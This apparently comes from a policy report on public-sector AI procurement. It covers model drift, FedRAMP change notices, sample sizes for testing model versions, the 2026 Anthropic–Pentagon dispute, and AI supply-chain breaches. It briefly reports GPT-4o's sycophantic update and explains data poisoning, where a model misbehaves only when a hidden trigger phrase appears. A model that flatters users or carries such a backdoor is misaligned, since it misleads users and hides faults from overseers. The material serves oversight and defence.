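*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of this problem, compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code.

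Formatting marks that a person would ignore may cause a failure when a program passes the answer straight to another program. Both GPT-4 versions had dated names, so the study measured the difference between two known models. Customers who used the undated name "gpt-4" moved from one to the other without doing anything. Both models are long obsolete, and the figures don't show how much current models change.

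In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. Within days the company made two more changes, first editing the system prompt to limit the damage and then restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the standard tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

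Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran its models in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different configuration. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

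The users, who were reading the answers, noticed both problems before the suppliers understood them. At the benefits office nobody reads the batch file, so a slight rise in the number of wrong incomes could go unnoticed for months.

### What US cloud rules require

Government security approval depends on officials knowing what they are approving. Before accepting the remaining risk, they receive a description of the system and evidence that its controls work. In the United States, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services so that many agencies can rely on one assessment.

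FedRAMP asks suppliers to report *significant* changes, which it defines, following NIST, as those "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system" (FedRAMP, *Significant Changes*). Suppliers previously had to give 30 days' notice before any such change, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), require advance notice only for the largest changes.

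| Type of change | Notice to agencies | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | None given |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | Adding models to an approved AI service, without exposing federal customers' data to new services |
| Transformative | At least 30 business days before, with final plans at least 10 business days before, and again afterwards | A new AI capability that affects federal customers' data in a different way, such as training on it |

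Suppliers could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026. Since that date, services seeking certification under FedRAMP's newer track, 20x, have had to follow them. Services already certified under 20x, and all services on the older Rev5 track, must follow them from 1 January 2027. Both groups get a grace period, which ends on 1 June 2027 for Rev5.

If the benefits office were a US federal agency, its supplier could add a new model and report it two working weeks later. At 800 applications a working day, the office could process 8,000 applications before the notice arrived. The office might also receive no notice at all. The examples in the rules don't include a rewritten system prompt or a retired model. A supplier could plausibly treat a new prompt as routine, since that category includes normal fixes and improvements made in a regular development cycle. A supplier might also not count a change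 as significant if it made the model read payslips less accurately but didn't make it less secure.

When suppliers do give notice, they must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers, and include an analysis of the business or security impact. They do not have to report accuracy on any agency's work. They must keep 12 months of notices available, which would at least help the office connect a problem in October with a change in August.

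FedRAMP has sensible reasons for easing the rules. Prior approval delays security repairs as well as new capabilities, which FedRAMP (2026) wants the government to get "without undue delay". It insists that the new process still requires strict change management. During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* said that officials who authorise a service "are expected to account for the risk" that its supplier will change it. For an AI component, that means running their own tests.

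### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the old version of the tool reads monthly income correctly in 95% of applications and a new version does so in 92%. Over a year, the new version would propose 6,000 more wrong incomes. To detect this drop in accuracy, the office needs *labelled cases*, which are past applications for which a person has established the right answer.

If the office tests each version on its own random sample, the number of cases for each version is approximately

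*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a real fall of this size. With 0.95 and 0.92, the formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

The office therefore needs about 2,120 labelled cases in total for the two versions to detect a fall from 95% to 92%. Detecting a fall half as large, to 93.5%, would take almost 3,800 cases for each version. A test on 100 cases per version would detect the fall to 92% only about one time in seven.

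The office can save much of this work by running both versions on the same cases. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the hard applications, and the test has to allow for that luck. On the same cases, luck of that kind affects both versions equally. Applications that both versions get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better, so only the cases where they differ count. If *b* is the share that the new version breaks and *c* the share that it repairs, the number of cases is approximately

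*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

The accuracy falls by three percentage points in each row below, but the number of cases depends on how much the two versions disagree.

| Cases the new version breaks | Cases it repairs | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | about 440 |
| 5% | 2% | about 610 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | about 1,060 |

Even if the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, as in the last row, the office labels one set of 1,060 applications instead of two. Successive versions from the same supplier probably share many mistakes, so the first two rows are more likely to apply. At ten minutes a case, labeling 440 cases would take about 73 hours, compared with 353 hours for 2,120.

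The office can run this paired test only if it still has the old version or has saved its outputs. It should save the outputs, because a supplier that changes a model without notice may not offer the old one for comparison. It should also run the old version twice on the same cases to see how much the outputs differ when the model has not changed.

The easiest labels to get for testing a new version are the values that caseworkers have already approved, but those began as the tool's own proposals. If a caseworker missed an error, a new version that read the payslip correctly would be marked wrong because it disagreed with the approved value. Someone therefore has to label the test cases from the original documents, without seeing the tool's proposals.

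A random sample also gives little information about the people most at risk. If 10% of applicants send difficult documents, a sample of 1,060 contains about 106 such cases. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 84.5% to 79.5% for this group would take about 920 difficult cases per version with separate samples, or 9,200 applications chosen at random. The office should deliberately pick difficult documents and report their results separately. If it tests all 12 fields, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%, assuming the fields are independent. It therefore needs a stricter threshold for each field or a second test to confirm an alarm.

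### Fixing the version

*Version pinning* means fixing a system to one dated version of a model, so that the model does not change without a decision. This prevents the supplier from replacing the model behind a general name, but suppliers do not always offer dated versions. In their experiment on a municipal aid tool, Cisneros-González and colleagues pinned three of their four models. The fourth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had only a general name, as did the OpenAI model that judged the results. The researchers ran every query on 6 August 2026 to limit any change on the supplier's side. A benefits office cannot do the same because it has to process applications all year.

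Pinning also covers only the model. It would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025, because the fault was in the servers.

An office that pins a model version to keep its behaviour stable also keeps that version's security weaknesses. OpenAI's newer models, for example, resist injected instructions much better than the ones they replaced. Suppliers can adjust the filters around an older model, but improving the resistance that comes from training requires a new version rather than a small patch, and the new version may read payslips differently.

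Eventually the supplier stops supporting the old version or switches it off. Once unsupported, the version counts as legacy under the UK's new definition. The longer an office waits to upgrade, the more versions it skips and the more of its prompts and correction rules depend on how the old model behaves.

Pinning is still better than accepting every change as it comes, provided the office treats the pin as temporary. It could set a date for the next move, keep labelled cases ready so that testing takes less time, and run the new version beside the old one before switching. How long to spend on these checks depends on the exposure. A delay of some weeks matters little for a tool that reads only the agency's own files, but the benefits office reads documents from strangers, so each week on a weaker model adds risk.

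### When a government orders a model out

An agency can also lose a model because of a dispute unrelated to its performance. In the largest example, President Donald Trump told all US federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses", insisting on keeping its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

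Civilian agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude. On 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", though an agency with a good map of its systems would already have known those dependencies.

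The Defense Department had more to remove, because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and contractors supplied products that contained the model or that they had built with its help. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to defence contractors.

Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence, which had switched "months ago". In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools.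 *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that retells the BBC's reporting, attributes the overrun to Claude's presence in several systems.

Officials and contractors say the replacement went smoothly. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster. Both men have an interest in the replacement going well, and Michael gave impressions rather than test results. The four models in the Spanish experiment differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, so replacing one model with another can change a system's safety without its users noticing.

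A model is easier to replace when people use it directly, because they can adapt to the new one as they go. A system like Maven passes a model's output to other software, which cannot adapt in this way. GenAI.mil, the department's chat portal for staff, is an easier case. The department added ChatGPT and Grok to it on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. An official told Vincent that other software could not connect to the portal and that staff could not build agents with it.

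Michael conceded that the department's reliance on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." Having several models available reduces that risk, but an agency has to test each one on its own work, because an untested backup offers little protection in an emergency.

Each side's legal case depends partly on whether a supplier can change a model after delivery. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave it a veto over military operations, that it might disable or alter Claude in the middle of one, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the designation on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control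 over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answered that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It said it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It also said that deployed models did not change, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it for use. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its public criticism.

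On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed with Anthropic. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated unlawfully and had no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that the government's record did not explain why testing each model before use would miss drift or hidden biases.

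The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a separate case about a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Static models address the fear of a change during an operation, and they protect a customer better than a dated version name for a model on the supplier's servers. They do not resolve the majority's concern, because the department would eventually have needed a new version from Anthropic, and a test for ordinary errors may not find a change that someone meant to hide.

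On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the legally required notice (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself put Claude back into the department's systems, since Judge Lin also recognised that the department may choose any AI supplier.

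## Suppliers behind the supplier

When the Defense Department banned Claude, it had to deal with its contractors' products as well as its own systems. An agency that buys a product also depends on whatever the maker relies on. A system's *software supply chain* is all the outside code, services, models and credentials it depends on, including those of its suppliers' suppliers.

### One approval, many suppliers

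The benefits office approved one company, the vendor of its document tool. That company runs the tool on a rented cloud host and sends each prompt to a model provider. The tool extracts text from PDF files with a *library*, code that other programmers publish for anyone to use, which relies on further libraries. A *connector*, which links two services, fetches files from the document store. The office reviewed the vendor's security, but its staff have probably never heard of most of the other suppliers.

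Suppose the tool depends on 40 suppliers, including the vendor, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in that reaches its customers. The chance of at least one such break-in in a year is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Even if the vendor became perfectly secure, the figure would fall only to 32%. The numbers are invented, and in practice the vendor and the cloud host matter far more than an obscure library. But a thorough review of the vendor alone can leave much of the risk unexamined.

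The best-known example is SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software helped many federal agencies monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number of those customers, including nine federal agencies. The agencies' computers accepted the updates because the digital signature was genuine, but a signature only identifies who issued a file and doesn't guarantee that the file is safe.

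The attackers added the backdoor while SolarWinds' servers were turning the source code into a finished program, so a review of the source code would not have found it. An article in Lawfare about a later breach at the network equipment company F5 also concludes that a capable state can plant a backdoor without altering source code.

### What AI adds to the chain

AI products have the same supply chain as other software, plus some links that ordinary security checks cover poorly, such as the model file. Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle, which can store instructions as well as numbers. A program that opens a pickle file carries out those instructions, so opening a model can start malware. Safer formats hold only numbers, but a model may still come with a *loader*, a small program that the user runs to set it up.

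A virus scanner can recognise known malware inside a model file, but it may miss a loader that contains nothing harmful and downloads malware when someone runs it. An agency's rules on installing software may not help either if staff think of a model as data.

Connectors and plug-ins can expose data through stored access tokens. To let a chatbot read its customer records, a company usually approves an *OAuth token*, a long string of characters that the records service accepts in place of a password. The chatbot's supplier stores the token and may use it for months. Ordinary checks cover the supplier's security certificates and an administrator's approval of the connection. After that, anyone who holds the token can use it without a password or a second login step. The FBI warned in *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) that a malicious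 app's activity with such tokens can look like a trusted app's.

Some AI agents also fetch new code while they work. An agent that needs to convert a spreadsheet may find a package online and install it. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate warns that this exposes organisations to untrusted code, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can use a persuasive description to get a malicious tool chosen. A security scan before launch does not cover code the agent installs later. The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions.

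The hardest part to check is what a model learned. Attackers can plant false or malicious material in training data, which security specialists call *data poisoning*. Suppliers often do not publish their training data, and no agency could read it all if they did. Tests on ordinary cases can miss poisoning, because a poisoned model might misbehave only when a document contains a particular phrase. If that phrase appeared in one application in 10,000, a random sample of 1,060 past cases, the size the benefits office needed to compare two versions, would include it only about 10% of the time. If the attacker waited until after launch to use the phrase, no past case would contain it.

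Poisoning did not feature in either of the following incidents. The attackers used stolen tokens in one and a malicious loader in the other.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and record sales leads. Its owner, the US company Salesloft, says more than 5,000 customers use its products. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, a cloud service that holds customer records and support requests, and Drift stored the tokens for these connections.

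The attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Between March and June 2025 they downloaded material, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to The Record's *Salesloft*, which describes the findings of the security firm Mandiant. They then got into Drift's cloud storage and took the tokens. From 8 to at least 18 August they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce customers, as Google's investigators Larsen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They searched the data for passwords and keys to more systems. They did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce's own platform.

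Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. Salesloft initially told customers that the campaign affected only those with a Salesforce connection, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens the attackers stole.

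Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of how its data was stolen. On 12 August someone logged in to its Salesforce account with the Salesloft connection's credential. Over the next few days, the intruder counted records, studied how the support team worked and looked up the limits on data requests. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare's staff later reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

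Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift's tokens on 20 August but did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, six days after the theft. Cloudflare then found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, which customers had pasted into support requests. It saw no suspicious activity with those tokens and replaced them all. The theft therefore put some of Cloudflare's customers at risk, though they may never have heard of Drift.

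None of the accounts describes a failure by the chatbot's model, and the same attack could have succeeded against a connected calendar or mailing-list tool. AI increased the exposure because companies had connected a new product to their records and given it lasting access. According to Krebs on Security, Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack uses "authorization sprawl" to mean accumulated access that lets attackers move between systems as legitimate users. He says such attacks often escape detection because the attackers use only access the organisation has already granted.

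Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its outside connections every week. A stolen token would therefore stop working within days, although attackers who still had access to the supplier's storage could steal the new one. Cloudflare also recommends accepting connections only from expected internet addresses. This might have stopped the attackers, whose requests came from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

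CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account, how they reached the cloud storage or why the tokens were there. A customer could not have answered those questions by reviewing its own security.

### Whether the breach reached public bodies

*Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an online tracker, lists no public bodies among the confirmed victims. But it lists only 31 organisations, fewer than one in 20 of the victims Google knew about, so this is weak evidence that governments were unaffected. Several of the listed companies, including Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sell security products to governments.

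Stolen Salesforce data has exposed government staff. 404 Media's *Hackers Say They Have Personal Data of Thousands* reports that in October 2025 a member of a hacking group claimed to have used the data to compile personal details of tens of thousands of US officials, including National Security Agency employees. 404 Media corroborated samples of the data but did not connect them to Drift. They may have come from another campaign in the FBI's alert, in which criminals phoned company staff and persuaded them to grant access to Salesforce. Either way, an agency can secure its own systems and still have its employees' details stolen from a company that serves them.

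A benefits office could suffer a similar breach directly. If the office put a chatbot on its website and let the chatbot record conversations in a cloud case system, the chatbot's supplier would hold a token for that system. Claimants would type bank details and medical information into the chat, as Cloudflare's customers pasted in their access tokens.

### A fake OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Agencies could use it to strip names and addresses from letters before staff send them to another model. On 7 May, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a malicious copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The copy was named Open-OSS/privacy-filter and repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*,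 2026).

The Hugging Face page for a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter told users to copy the files and run a script, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo* (2026). The files included a loader that downloaded and ran an *infostealer*, a program that collects passwords and other credentials, on Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled access. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the files to assume their computer was compromised and replace every credential accessible from it. For a developer in a government office, those credentials could include the keys to the agency's cloud services.

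The page was among the most popular on the site that day, with more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures to make the page look legitimate, so the download count gives no useful estimate of how many people ran the malware. Developers often use popularity as a rough sign of safety, but because it can be faked, it is a poor check on a model from an unfamiliar publisher.

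The harmful code was in the loader, not in the model's weights. An agency could have avoided it by following the link on OpenAI's website to the genuine release. Email attachment filters would not have helped, because the user downloaded the files from a well-known site.

### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a piece of software, in a format that other programs can read. If researchers found a security hole in the library that extracts text from PDFs, the benefits office could use the list to check within minutes whether its document tool contained that library. Without a list, it would have to ask the vendor, who might have to ask someone else.

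The US government set out the minimum contents of an SBOM in 2021. In August 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, proposed an update with four additions, which CISA (2025) opened to public comment until 3 October:

- the *component hash*, a short string that a formula computes from a file, so that anyone can check whether two copies are identical
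- the component's licence
- the name of the tool that produced the list
- the *generation context*, meaning whether the tool worked from the source code, the build or the finished program

The final version, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out on 29 July 2026 with the backing of 17 other organisations. It raises the number of fields from seven to 17, and the new ones include a digital signature by whoever made the list. The list's maker must mark missing information as unknown instead of leaving it out, which would help with old software whose origins nobody can trace.

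The new version of the guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) creates no legal duty and has no test for components that a supplier has left out, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out. An agency can require an SBOM in a contract, but it still needs software to read the list and someone to act on the results.

The 2026 elements apply to AI and cloud software but leave any extra fields for those products to other documents. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published a supplementary list for AI. It covers models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and other dependencies, according to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). This list is also voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*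 (2026) suggests that it could help organisations meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

A good list would have helped in each of the three incidents, but it would not have prevented any of them by itself.

| Incident | What a complete list could have revealed | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Which systems ran an affected version of Orion, once the warning came | The backdoor, which was inside an official component |
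| Salesloft Drift | That an organisation used Drift, if its list covered cloud services | The tokens, what they opened and where Salesloft kept them |
| Fake Privacy Filter | A producer other than OpenAI, and files that did not match OpenAI's | The malware that the loader downloaded later |

In the SolarWinds case, the hash would have falsely reassured customers. SolarWinds would have computed it from the file it shipped, which already contained the backdoor, so every customer's copy would have matched. The generation context is more useful here because it shows whether the list was made from the source code. Such a list describes the program before the attackers changed it, so an investigator would know not to rely on it to rule out tampering during the build.

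None of the 17 fields records the permissions or credentials that a component holds. A Drift customer with a perfect SBOM would still have needed a separate inventory of its tokens, showing what each could access and when it expired. Larsen and colleagues told customers to start with the page in Drift's settings that lists its connections. The G7 additions would not have helped either, because the chatbot's models and datasets had no part in the theft.

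A list could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter only if someone had compared it with OpenAI's. Attackers who copy a description can also write a false list, and an SBOM that an agency generates after running the loader comes too late. The signature field makes forgery harder if the reader checks who signed. Naming the datasets would do little against poisoning, because an entry such as "public web pages" does not show which pages someone tampered with.

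### FedRAMP's warning to slow vendors

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI then traced the intrusion to models it had been testing. Two days after OpenAI's statement, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, spoke to cloud vendors at a conference in Washington. Some companies had complained that they lacked the resources to deal within days with known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. Waterman replied, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", and said such companies should not be selling software to anyone, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

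He announced no new enforcement and named no company, but FedRAMP had set a deadline two weeks earlier. Its new rules on vulnerabilities become mandatory for every certified cloud service on 7 December 2026, and services that still do not follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification, according to *Emergency Test* (2026). In that notice, FedRAMP calls the monthly scans that most services on the older Rev5 track rely on "insufficient". Under the new rules, suppliers should begin reducing the risk from the most serious flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential impact. They could do this by switching off a feature while they prepare a full repair.

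Patching quickly matters more as AI models get better at finding and exploiting flaws. But patching would not have protected anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter. It would not have protected Drift's customers either, because the thieves used valid tokens. SolarWinds customers who installed updates promptly got the backdoor sooner.

FedRAMP's deadlines apply to cloud suppliers but not to the mainframes and old file stores their products connect to, some of which no longer get patches. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials and security experts say that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

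## Who is responsible when a decision goes wrong

When a government tool contributes to a wrong decision, every company in its supply chain can point to another. The argument is harder to settle because people use "responsible" to mean four different things:

- *Traceability* is the ability to establish what caused the decision.
- *Answerability* is the duty to explain the decision to someone, such as the claimant or an appeal tribunal.
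- *Fault* is a failure to take care that the party could reasonably have taken.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to put the decision right or pay for the harm.

### One refusal, five parties

Suppose a mother of two who earns £1,900 a month applies to the benefits office. The income limit is £2,200 for a household of three and £1,400 for someone living alone, so the office should pay her. It refuses because the document tool proposed a household size of one.

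Five parties contributed to the mistake. In June the agency added a fifth page to its application form and moved the questions about children there. The integrator, a company the office had hired to connect the tool to its systems, had written the connection to send only the first four pages. Until August the model left the household size blank on such forms, and a caseworker filled it in. The software vendor then switched to a newer model, which its developer had trained to leave fewer answers blank, and the new model entered "1". The caseworker approved the value without opening the form.

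| Party | What it can help trace | Whom it must answer to | Fault | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | What was on the screen | A manager | Depends on the time and instructions given | Rarely personal |
| Agency | The form and the decision | The claimant and the tribunal | Changed the form without testing the tool | Must correct the decision and pay arrears |
| Integrator | The four-page limit | The agency, under its contract | Depends on whether anyone had told it the form might grow | To the agency, if it broke the contract |
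| Software vendor | Which model ran, and when | The agency, under its contract | Changed the model without checking blank fields | To the agency, if it broke the contract |
| Model developer | What changed between versions | The vendor, under its terms of service | Hard to show, since it had never seen the form | Usually limited by those terms |

If any of the five parties had acted differently, the office would probably have paid the claimant. The agency is liable to her whether or not its staff were careless, because it made the decision. The integrator's four-page limit is the most obvious cause, but she has no contract with the integrator, and it may not be at fault if the agency's specification described a four-page form.

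The office can pay her as soon as it knows that three people live in the household, without tracing the cause. It does need to trace the cause for the other claimants with children, because it can find them only once it knows about the missing page.

### When nobody can establish the cause

The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records and the result is wrong. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action, and each sees only part of the task. Because the logs are scattered and the agents' reasoning is hard to follow, investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The organisation therefore cannot easily explain the outcome, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

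Language models also make errors harder to reproduce. With an ordinary program, an investigator can usually reproduce a mistake by entering the same data. The agencies warn that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt, because of randomness in the model or changes in the surrounding information.

Suppose the new model enters "1" on 30% of forms with a missing page and leaves the field blank on the rest. An investigator who reruns the mother's application five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing only blanks, and may then conclude that the tool works. If the error appears, that shows only that the model can make it, not that it did in her case. If the vendor has changed the model again, the reruns may provide no evidence about the version that processed her form.

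The office therefore has to save what the model received and returned at the time. The Five Eyes agencies point out that full logs of agent systems can be very large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. The benefits tool is simpler. If the text sent and returned takes up 50 kilobytes per case, a year's applications fill 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Protecting that copy of claimants' data and deciding how long to keep it would be harder than storing it.

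For systems with several agents, the agencies recommend a single log of all exchanges between the agents, readable records of the tools they use, and references showing where the key parts of an answer came from. Agents should not be able to write to the logs. Even a complete log can mislead, as in the guidance's procurement case, where the entries seemed to show a trusted agent doing its job. The agencies therefore also tell organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

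### The official who signs

An agency can try to avoid these difficulties by arguing that an official approved the decision and is therefore responsible for it. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The tool only proposes, and the official decides.
2. The official is able to notice a wrong proposal.
3. An official who could have noticed it and did not is at fault.
4. If the official is at fault, nobody else is.

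On paper, an official usually makes the final decision, but courts may look at what happens in practice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A benefits caseworker who approves nearly everything an AI system proposes may be in a similar position to that lender.

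The official is more likely to notice a wrong proposal with more time to check it, and the agency controls that time. If comparing all 12 fields with the papers takes ten minutes a case, 800 applications a day take about 133 hours, or 19 caseworkers on seven-hour days. At two minutes a case, the agency needs four caseworkers. If managers provide only four, they have in effect decided that most forms will not be opened, whatever the staff instructions require.

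Responsibility also depends on how people treat a machine's advice, and the evidence on automation bias is mixed. In 2023, the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments. Participants assessed a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result. Participants in the second experiment also followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they thought it came from the algorithm or the expert.

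The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These experiments measured whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. A caseworker who accepts almost any proposal, from a colleague or a machine, would show no automation bias on this measure but would still approve the mother's refusal. Participants also judged a prediction about a teacher, which differs from checking hundreds of routine values a week.

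The results of interviews are similar. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic decision tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But interviews probably understate deference, because people may not notice or admit their own.

There is less evidence on how well people check the output of language models. Checking worked well in the small Bangladeshi land records trial, where operators compared short entries with a page in front of them. Michigan's investigators, who were working with a rule-based system, let many wrong fraud findings through. Checking seems to work when reviewers can easily see the original and their job is to compare the output with it, and it probably works less well when they apply the same faulty rules as the machine.

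At this scale, a missed error does not by itself prove that a caseworker was at fault. If a tool with 98% accuracy proposes 48,000 wrong values in a year and caseworkers catch 90% of them, they still approve 4,800, or about 250 for each of 19 caseworkers. An individual can still be at fault, for example by approving cases unread when there was time to read them.

Several parties can be at fault for the same decision, so the caseworker's carelessness would not excuse the agency for changing its form without testing it. A signature does establish that a named person in the office must be able to explain the refusal, which helps the claimant if that person has access to the form and the tool's original output.

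### Robodebt

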